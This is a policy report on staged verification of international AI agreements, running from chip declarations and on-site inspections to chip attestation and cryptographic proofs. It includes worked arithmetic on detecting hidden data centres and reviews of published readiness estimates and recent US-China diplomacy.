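# Staged Verification of AI Agreements: From Declarations to Hardware-Backed Guarantees

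## What an AI agreement would have to verify, and where matters stand

Staged verification is a way of building an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) before all the tools for policing it exist. The parties begin with checks they could carry out today. Each state declares what AI chips it has, exchanges records with the others, and admits visitors to its data centres. As better tools mature, the parties add measuring equipment in the data centres, then signed reports from the chips, then mathematical proofs about what the chips computed. A stage is a period of the agreement in which one set of these checks is in force.

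The plan would let states sign an agreement years earlier than they otherwise could. Its main risk is that a stage meant to be temporary remains in force indefinitely, and the parties keep relying on each other's word despite having promised better verification. How much that would matter depends on what the weak early checks would miss.

In this report, the prover is the state or company whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the state or international body that checks it. In a treaty between rivals, each state has both roles.

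### Why rivals would want checks

Suppose two rival states agree not to train AI models above a certain size, because they fear that such models could help terrorists build weapons or could escape human control. If one state cheats, the other falls behind and the dangerous model exists anyway. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, where they warn that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same. Shared fear can bring enemies together, as it did the United States and the Soviet Union after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but they think that even then states might cooperate only if they can check on each other.

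The prover can also benefit from checks. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which hurts harmless buyers there as well as military ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could see how buyers used the chips, it could perhaps sell more of them and still protect itself.

A verifier does not have to catch the forbidden act itself, because a state's refusal of an agreed check can also count against it. The other parties can presume the worst, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and the treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. Even perfect verification achieves little if the rule is badly chosen. Whether a given limit on training keeps dangerous models from appearing is a separate, hard question.

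### Why chips are the thing to count

Governments worry about what AI models can do, but nobody can yet inspect a model's inner workings well enough to satisfy a suspicious outsider, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out. (The board is a panel of independent scientists, and "frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose systems.) Data and algorithms are no easier to control, since anyone who has them can copy them.

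Computing power, or "compute", by contrast, comes from physical chips, mostly in large data centres that are hard to overlook. Governments can count, measure and withhold these chips. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips also come from very few places, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

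The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A treaty can cap the total FLOP used in a run.

Chips are still only indirect evidence of the AI activity an agreement would cover. The same chip can train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, so its presence in a building proves little about its use. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction and so escape checks that depend on where the hardware is.

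### Two questions

Baker and colleagues divide the work of a verifier into two questions.

1. Are the declared uses of AI chips compliant? The verifier has to establish that the prover produced its models and their outputs in the way it described. It also has to establish that the models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, for instance that a model passed a certain safety test.
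2. Are there undeclared uses? Here the verifier has to account for everything that the known data centres did, and then to rule out data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it does not know about.

Verification has to answer both questions well. A state could document every declared training run accurately and carry out a forbidden one elsewhere, or it could declare every chip it owns and lie about what it uses them for.

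### A worked case

An invented example makes it possible to compare the stages. The numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and describe no real country.

In a hypothetical case, a state declares 1,000,000 AI chips in 40 data centres of 25,000 chips each and accepts a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on each training run. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is 40% of its rated 10¹⁵. The state could cheat in two ways.

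The first is a hidden-site violation: the state holds 50,000 further chips at a place that it never declared, and trains there. The second is a misuse violation: it trains in one of the 40 declared centres, using all 25,000 chips for a run that the treaty forbids. In both cases the time needed to reach the cap is the cap divided by the number of chips times the speed of each:

- Hidden site: 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 500,000 seconds, or about 6 days.
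- Misuse of one centre: 10²⁵ ÷ (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days.

These are the moments when the state first breaks the rule. A cheating state would probably want a model well over the cap, and a run ten times the cap would take 58 days at the hidden site or 116 days in the declared centre. A smaller hidden site with 5,000 chips would need 58 days just to reach the cap, but would be easier to hide.

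Counting chips does little to verify compliance. By the same formula, the 1,000,000 declared chips together could perform 10²⁵ operations in 25,000 seconds, about seven hours, and so more than 1,200 times in a year. The state therefore legally holds far more hardware than it needs to break the cap, and whether it complies depends only on how it uses that hardware. The hidden site's chips amount to 5% of the declared stock, so an estimate of the state's total holdings with a 5% margin of error would not expose them.

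The hidden site falls under the second question of Baker and colleagues, but misuse can fall under either. If the state leaves the forbidden run out of its records and reports the centre as idle, it has made an undeclared use of known chips. If it reports the run but disguises it, for example as three unrelated runs of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the declared use is not what the state claims. A verifier who only checks that every chip-hour appears in the records would miss the disguise.

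### Showing compliance without giving away secrets

The most direct way to settle the misuse question would be to give the verifier the code, the training data, and the finished model, including its weights. No leading AI power is likely to agree, because a verifier with a copy of the model can run it, and giving a rival that copy would amount to giving the model away. Companies have the same worry about their competitors.

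Even basic facts about computing hardware can be sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which is most acute where the hardware's location or capacity reveals something of strategic value. In the worked case, verification depends on a list of 40 sites, which could also help an adversary choose targets for spying or, in a war, for missile strikes.

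The verifier wants to learn whether any run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, and the prover wants it to learn nothing else. Much of the technical work on verification is an attempt to get closer to meeting both aims. Baker and colleagues also warn that a checking system without guardrails could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it, so they confine their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months.

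### The stages in brief

The stages differ in what equipment they need and in how far the verifier still has to take the prover's word.

1. Declarations and data exchange. The prover states what chips it has, where they are and what it uses them for. It also regularly shares detailed records, such as chip serial numbers, that the verifier can compare with other records.
2. On-site visits. Inspectors go to data centres and see whether the chips are there, in the numbers and of the types that the prover declared.
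3. Retrofitted monitoring. Technicians add measuring equipment, such as power meters or devices on the network cables, to data centres that already exist, without changing the chips. The verifier may combine the readings with recomputation, which means running part of a declared workload again to see whether it gives the recorded result.
4. Chip attestation. The chip itself produces a signed report about its identity and the software it is running, using a key held inside it.
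5. Cryptographic proofs. The prover publishes a commitment, a short digital fingerprint that fixes a record without revealing it, and later shows that the record obeys the rules. In the most ambitious version it does so with a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data.

Baker and colleagues arrange many of the same tools, along with whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage, as six layers that could work side by side. The idea of introducing the tools in sequence comes from how long some would take to deploy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that sophisticated on-chip tools would need a few years to reach enough of the world's chips, so an incremental approach would have to begin with something else, such as self-reporting or audit trails that are hard to falsify.

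### Where matters stand in late 2026

No international agreement yet caps training runs. Existing compute thresholds are in domestic law and rely on self-reporting. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set one at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as in the worked case. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold carries "systemic risk". The developer calculates the training compute itself and must notify the European Commission if it exceeds the threshold. The United States and China also have various reporting requirements. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says bluntly that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

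Pressure for something stronger has come partly from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but does not itself create any checks.

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the phrase. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Coordination among companies in democracies would come next and coordination with authoritarian governments last, with due regard for "the challenges of verifying compliance". Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun to work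 with such evaluators. This is real outside checking, but one company volunteered for it, and a foreign government could not rely on it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and six AI firms, is broader and looser. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms in three points, the last of which was "police yourselves". The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Another state would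 not learn from such an audit how many chips a company has or how large its training runs were.

The United States and China now talk about AI more than they did, though from a low base. The two governments held one official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries in the summer of 2026. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) notes with some surprise that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, more than two years after the last.

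The incident hotline followed in September, during Xi's state visit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed it from the Chinese side. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline may well stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it verifies nothing, because it carries only what the sender chooses to send. The state in the worked case could answer every call promptly while running its hidden site.

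Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement would also be hard to verify, because an inventory of chips would not show whether someone in the chain of command made a decision. EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) that at the same summit Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

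Washington currently relies more on withholding chips than on checking how they are used. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, AsiaOne reported, and in November the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access further, including to chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Bessent added that China has ordered few H200s while it builds up its own chip industry. This will make future verification harder, because American firms' sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's chips.

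Researchers are still working on verification between the United States and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western authors, draws on past cooperation and argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two states can work together. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Distrust could delay even these exchanges.

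## Why the stages come in this order

The five stages run roughly from measures states could take next year to technology that nobody has built yet. The order reflects how ready the tools are, but also that some tools are of little use until others are in place, and that inspectors with enough access can partly substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Most published work on verification rates how ready the tools are, and only a little of it proposes a sequence.

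### How ready the tools are

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a functional prototype or a production system. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them. The ratings are one author's reading of the literature, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

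Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how long each measure would take to design and put in place. They assume a worldwide political effort like the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

| Stage | Ansari's rating | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
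|---|---|---|
| Declarations and data exchange | Chip registry: near-term | Chip registry: under 1 year |
| On-site visits | Currently deployable | Counting and identifying chips: under 1 year |
| Retrofitted monitoring | Power metering: deployable for coarse detection, near-term for telling AI from other work | Recognising approved work from power and network readings: under 2 years. Recomputation: 1–5 years |
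| Chip attestation | Near-term using today's commercial features, requires R&D if it must withstand a hostile state | Secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure for each AI chip: 2–5 years |
| Cryptographic proofs | Requires R&D | – |

The two columns broadly agree, and they support Ansari's main finding that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature. Attestation shows why a single rating can mislead. Nvidia's H100 chip can already sign reports about itself, but Nvidia designed the feature to protect cloud customers from one another. Under a treaty, the chip's owner may be the one cheating, and could use a laboratory and a state's budget to open the chip up.

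Readiness doesn't explain the whole order, though. Ansari rates inspections as more mature than a chip registry, yet declarations come first.

### What has to come first

Inspectors can visit only the data centres they know about, and they can notice a missing chip only if they know how many there should be. Scher and Thiergart's low-tech scheme for locating chips therefore begins with self-reports. Each country reports where its data centres are, identifies and counts the chips in them, and keeps this register up to date. Inspectors then look for a random sample of the listed chips.

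Attestation needs a list even more, because a signed report is evidence only about the chip that sent it. Suppose that all 1,000,000 declared chips in the worked case send accurate reports every day. The 50,000 chips at the hidden site send nothing, so a verifier who has only the reports sees nothing wrong. If the verifier also has manufacturers' records showing that 1,050,000 chips went to that state, the verifier can see that 50,000 are unaccounted for.

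Technicians must find existing chips before they can fit monitoring equipment to them. Cryptographic proofs have a similar limit, because even a flawless proof that a recorded run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP provides no information about a run that the state never recorded.

Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion about tamper-proof chips that block forbidden work, one of the most ambitious hardware ideas. Such chips would give technical assurance only after a less technical phase in which someone finds the chip factories, and perhaps the older computing clusters too.

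Scher and Thiergart think verification could eventually depend less on the registry. If AI chips carried a secure monitor that their owners could not disable, a verifier could govern the chips without knowing where they were. But somebody would first have to make sure that every chip left the factory with a working monitor and that nobody had tampered with it in transit, so verifiers would need the registry for years before they could do without it.

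### Access in place of missing technology

Inspectors would need no new technology to read the code that a data centre is running, and Scher and Thiergart give this as an example of how access can "trade off against" technological maturity. But such access would compromise secrecy, and they suggest that in some of the futures where states need verification, AI code and model weights could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

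Several of the near-term methods make the same trade on a smaller scale. Chips that can securely report their own location are at least two years away, so for now inspectors would count the chips and use cameras to check that nobody moved them. New firmware, the low-level software built into a device, could make today's chips stop working unless the verifier renewed a licence. A capable state could probably break that protection, but cameras might detect the attempt. Power readings alone are easy to fake, but if an inspector reads the code once while recording the power draw, that recording gives a reliable baseline for checking later readings without seeing the code again.

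*Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's work, says that inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology but would need a tighter and more detailed agreement among the participants, because inspectors have to get into the buildings.

The later stages are stricter than the early ones, but they can also be less intrusive. If a chip can prove what it ran, its owner does not have to show an inspector the code. A prover with secrets to protect therefore has its own reason to want the agreement to reach the later stages.

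The trade works only if states grant the access. Scher and Thiergart assume they will, since all their estimates assume strong political will. If a state submits declarations but turns inspectors away, the verifier has neither technology nor access to rely on. The first years of an agreement could be fairly demanding if access is good, but could otherwise amount to only an exchange of declarations.

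### Who actually proposes a sequence

Ansari divides verification into three layers. Domestic regulation comes first and uses what cloud companies already have or could soon collect: billing records, customer identity checks, and software that estimates what kind of work a customer is running. Bilateral enforcement comes next, with export controls, location tracking and remote attestation. Multilateral verification comes last, with meters built into chips, cryptographic proofs of training and international inspections. Ansari estimates that this layer is six to eight or more years away.

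In a diagram, Ansari describes the layers as "designed to be built sequentially", but the policy recommendations involve building the international frameworks in parallel with domestic rules. Inspection also looks out of place, because Ansari rates it as deployable today but puts it in the final layer. It is there because the layers are ordered by how many governments must agree, and tools are assigned to them afterwards. Inspectors could already count chips, but no state has yet agreed to let a multilateral body send them.

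Ansari justifies the order by analogy with nuclear weapons, saying that bilateral agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union preceded the multilateral Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the two countries first agreed to limit their own nuclear arsenals.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes a sequence of rules within a single stage. Chips that can attest would at first have to log large training runs, tie copies of the most capable models to approved machines, and check in periodically. None of these rules would limit what anyone trains. States would add stricter rules as trust grew. Gomes assumes hardware that is still years from wide use, so the proposal would begin roughly where a staged agreement reaches chip attestation.

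Baker and colleagues mostly rate how ready each of their six layers is, but they also hint at an order. The three layers that rely on people (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage) could be usable at short notice because they need no new hardware. A determined state could probably get round the other three (security features inside chips, network taps and external sensors) until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could start with the readier methods and secure the chips themselves over a longer period. They also think external devices suit the earlier years of an agreement, because such devices measure imprecisely and the margin of error matters more as dangerous training comes to need less compute.

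Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an outside audit of a company deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor at level 4 could rule out serious deception by the company, which is close to what a state would want to know about a rival.

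Brundage and colleagues recommend piloting level 3 and later level 4, which is a proposed order, though they wrote it for auditors and companies. Ansari describes level 4 as combining short-notice inspections with hardware attestation, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring. This again places inspection at the highest level, whereas Scher and Thiergart, who don't propose treaty stages, list it among the measures that would take less than a year. A visit agreed in advance to count chips is easy to arrange, but it is much harder to get anyone to accept an unannounced visit by people looking for deception.

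The five-stage order is largely an inference from readiness ratings and from what each tool needs in order to work. It is the order in which the tools would be used, and their development has to follow a different schedule. Scher and Thiergart want development of secure processors and mutually trusted data centres to begin early because these technologies would be used late.

### Why the lead times differ

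The lead time of a verification tool is the time between deciding to build it and having it widely in use. Published estimates for hardware range from about two to about eight years, partly because they describe different devices.

Scher and Thiergart's quickest serious option is to place a separate secure processor beside an existing AI chip, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. They estimate that this would take two to three years, including one year for mass production and installation. The processor can be much slower than an AI chip, so it is easier to secure and mass-produce. Technicians can also add it to chips that have already left the factory. Building the same protection into the AI chips themselves might take three to five years, because every chip designer would have to change its products and each state would have to be confident that nobody had built in a back door.

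*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers that Ansari cites, estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop governance features inside chips. It estimates another four years before enough of the world's chips have them, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

Much of the gap arises because one estimate ends when a device works and technicians have installed it, while the other ends when most computing power is covered. The assumed opponent also matters, because a chip meant to deter a company from dodging a fee can be ready long before one that must withstand tampering in a hostile state's laboratory.

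These lead times also start only when someone funds the work. On Scher and Thiergart's faster estimate, an add-on processor could have been nearly ready by now if work had begun when they wrote in November 2024. But Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for research on such devices in 2024, and a further $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. In April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had yet built the leading design or tested it against physical attack, so most of the lead time still remains.

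Cryptographic proofs are a partial exception. A proof that runs as software needs no new chip factory and no replacement of existing hardware, so it could in principle spread faster than a redesigned chip. However, it currently requires far too much computation to be practical for a frontier training run.

### The chips already in use

Suppose every new AI chip can attest from some date onward. The chips already in use on that date (the installed base) still can't. How quickly do these older chips stop mattering?

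If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is 2^(t/d) times its original size. If nobody scraps the old chips, they still supply the original amount, so their share of the total is 2^(−t/d).

Sales figures give a rough current value for *d*. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the year to November 2026, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Hardware costs have been falling by about 30% a year, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which Gomes cites, so a dollar buys about 1.43 times as much computing power each year. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia sells roughly 2.9 times as much computing power as a year ago. If that pace has held for some time, the stock of computing power grows equally fast and doubles about every eight months. This estimate is crude because it rests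 on one company and assumes that the price of AI chips falls in line with hardware in general, so the table includes slower growth too.

| Time since all new chips can attest | Old share, *d* = 8 | Old share, *d* = 10 | Old share, *d* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35% | 44% | 50% |
| 2 years | 13% | 19% | 25% |
| 4 years | 2% | 4% | 6% |

The table also helps to reconcile the published estimates. Scher and Thiergart say that new chips would take over a year to make up most of the stock, while Aarne and colleagues allow four years for sufficient coverage. Both could be right, since old chips fall below half of the stock within about a year and to a few per cent after four.

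This kind of dilution makes Gomes optimistic, on the argument that governance doesn't have to cover everything at once as long as it covers the new computing power coming into use. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, similarly set stricter standards for new production and allowed a transition of several years.

The comparison fails in one respect, because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total quantity of chemicals released, whereas a cap on training runs is a threshold. Ozone damage slows as releases fall, but a state can still cross the cap if it keeps enough old chips. In the worked case, if none of the state's 1,000,000 declared chips can attest and its computing power doubles every eight months, those chips supply only an eighth of that power after two years. But all 1,000,000 remain. The 25,000 in a single old data centre can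 still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days, and 50,000 old chips at a hidden site can do it in six.

Whether this matters depends on whether the cap rises over time. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely stop violations that need only a fixed amount of compute, since chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification as a way to monitor the frontier so that defenders understand new capabilities before those capabilities spread. A cap that rose in step with frontier training, doubling every six months, would be 16 times higher after two years, and the old data centre would then need 185 days to reach it. If the cap stays fixed because models above it are dangerous in themselves, the old chips could be used to evade it for as long as they run.

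The formula holds only if every new chip can attest. If a tenth of new chips come from factories outside the agreement, the share of computing power that can't attest is 21% after two years instead of 13%, and the total amount that can't attest has grown by 70%. Delay also makes the problem worse. If development takes two years, the stock of chips without attestation grows eightfold, at the same rate of growth, before the first chip that can attest ships.

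Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, or $30,000 each. At that price, replacing the old chips would cost the state in the worked case $30 billion. The alternatives are to fit the old chips with add-on processors or to keep inspecting them. Either way, the early stages can't end when attestation begins, because the registers and visits remain the main check on the chips that can't attest.

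### The time available

Requiring new features in every AI chip is practical only while a few companies make nearly all the chips. Ansari expects the leverage from this concentration to fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one, because chipmaking may spread to more countries and new methods may let developers train large models across many small sites. Ansari's sources disagree about how fast China is catching up. One describes its chipmaking as generations behind in key areas, while another finds its chips approaching parity with recent Western designs.

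If the work began in January 2027, the estimate by Aarne and colleagues would put widespread deployment between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The earliest date would narrowly meet or narrowly miss the pessimistic deadline, and the latest would still be a year or two before the optimistic one. Add-on processors depend less on this window, because technicians can fit them wherever they can find the chips.

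AI may move faster than either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, an agreement meant to take effect before then would have to rely on declarations, visits, people willing to talk, and perhaps some early sensor readings, because add-on processors would arrive in 2029 at the earliest. But an agreement that caused such a slowdown would also allow more time to build its later stages.

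AI could probably shorten the development phase, which accounts for most of the lead time in Scher and Thiergart's estimates. Baker and colleagues note that AI could lower the cost of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a chip or program does what its design says. Manufacturing, shipping and installation would speed up less. Even if AI halved Aarne and colleagues' development time, their total would fall only from 5.5–8 years to about 5–6, because the four years of deployment would remain. Rival governments would still want to test the finished device themselves, and might be especially wary of a design that came from the other side's AI.

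The same progress would help a state that wanted to cheat. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the mechanisms they describe would withstand an adversary with superintelligent AI. Automation could also weaken the early stages. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowing and interviews work because frontier AI takes hundreds of people, and a project with fewer staff has fewer people who might talk.

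## Declarations and data exchange

A declaration proves nothing by itself, so the value of this stage depends on the other records a verifier can check the declaration against. For AI chips, those records are less complete than one would expect, given how few factories make the chips.

### What a declaration would contain

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out reporting rules in some detail. Their treaty would be far stricter than the one in the worked case, with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and limits on research, but a looser agreement could borrow the rules. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and would then update it at least every 90 days. On this model, the state in the worked case would declare:

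- the location of each of its 40 data centres
- the type, number and serial numbers of the chips in each, and the network that connects them, since chips need fast links to train a model together
- every planned training run above a set size, with an estimate of its total FLOP
- every transfer of chips, 14 days in advance
- every chip that has broken or that the state wants to scrap.

Without the last item, a state could easily report that 50,000 chips had failed and then move them to the hidden site. Under the draft, a broken chip therefore counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

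The list should also include power capacity. The draft register omits it, though Scher and colleagues include data centre capacities in a proposed pre-treaty information exchange. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), so a centre with 25,000 such chips should need about 25 MW. If it had a 75 MW supply, the verifier would want to know what the other 50 MW were for.

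### What developers already have to disclose

None of the main disclosure laws requires such a register. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute and energy used to train them, and to give the documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and fine a developer that withholds information. These powers cover only models that developers bring to the European market, so a model that a government trained in secret for its own use would fall outside the law.

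California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, focus on safety procedures. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires an independent audit or an inventory of chips. California does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a treaty could likewise make a materially false declaration a violation in itself.

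### Why a false declaration is still useful

Requiring states to declare all their sites makes cheating easier to prove, even though a state that intends to cheat will leave its hidden site off the list. Suppose a rival's intelligence agency finds an undeclared building with 50,000 chips in it. If the treaty only caps training runs, the building is legal, and the accusers have to show that somebody inside trained a model past 10²⁵ FLOP, which they can hardly do from outside. If the treaty also requires a complete register, the undeclared building is itself a violation, and the accusers only have to show that it exists.

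A declaration also limits what a state can claim later, because every update has to agree with the earlier ones and with sales records, customs forms and electricity bills that other people wrote. The more detailed the declaration, the more places a contradiction can appear. Honest mistakes will also produce contradictions, so a treaty would need a period in which states can correct the register without penalty.

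Nuclear non-proliferation works in a similar way. States declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts, as Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. This history is also a warning for AI agreements, because a system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

### The chip balance

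A verifier can track chips to see whether any are missing, or search for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to work better because the supply chain is narrow, while a secret data centre may be hard to find, especially if the state spreads a training run over many small sites.

The basic sum resembles a stocktake:

chips delivered − chips retired − chips declared = chips unexplained

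In the worked case, deliveries minus retirements come to 1,050,000 chips and the state declares 1,000,000, which leaves 50,000 unexplained. Real records contain errors, so even an honest state's figures would rarely match exactly. The verifier therefore has to choose an alarm level, the number of unexplained chips above which it will demand an explanation.

Let σ be the standard error of the balance, the typical size of its random error, and assume the errors are normally distributed. To accuse an honest state no more than 5% of the time, the verifier must set the alarm threshold at least 1.645σ above zero. To catch the hidden site at least 95% of the time, it must set the threshold at least 1.645σ below 50,000. It can do both only if 3.29σ is at most 50,000, so σ can be no more than about 15,200 chips, or 1.4% of the total, with the threshold at 25,000.

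The chance of detection falls quickly as the records get worse. The false-alarm rate in this table is always 5%.

| Standard error of the records | Chance of detecting 50,000 hidden chips | Chance of detecting 5,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 13% |
| 2% | 77% | 8% |
| 3% | 48% | 7% |
| 5% | 24% | 6% |

Against the smaller site, the calculation does only slightly better than raising the alarm at random 5% of the time. Repeating it every 90 days is of limited help, because an error in recording a shipment in the first quarter remains in the second quarter's figures.

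### How good the records are

Records of new chips could be very good when the chips leave the factory. AI chip production has several bottlenecks: the chipmaker TSMC, the three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and ASML, the only company that makes the essential lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip from fabrication to installation. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose that inspectors compare a global registry with the factories' output logs, shipping documents and the purchase records of large cloud companies.

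Serial numbers would help further, because the verifier could match one list against another rather than estimate a total. Suppliers may not want to hand over complete sales records, so Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could spot-check a sample instead. If the suppliers' records list all 1,050,000 chips, one in 21 is at the hidden site. A random sample of 62 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing from the state's register.

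Nobody outside the companies has records like these today. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-known public totals, and its *AI chips* describes the sales figures as estimates from financial reports and company disclosures. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. A single bookkeeping error can also distort the totals. An April 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog* corrects a world total that was about 5% too high because Oracle's chips had not been subtracted from another category.

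Growth also creates a timing problem. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. If the state's own stock grew at that pace, the equivalent of about 36,000 of its present chips would arrive every two weeks. A delivery record two weeks ahead of the register would therefore be enough to set off the alarm. The parties could prevent this by counting everything as of an agreed date.

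### Chips that leave the records

The larger difficulty is that a cheating state would avoid having the chips delivered in its own name. Buyers have already done this to evade American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

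The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of it, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. An estimate from sellers' listings supports the general scale. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The stock the sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warns that these data are probably unreliable.

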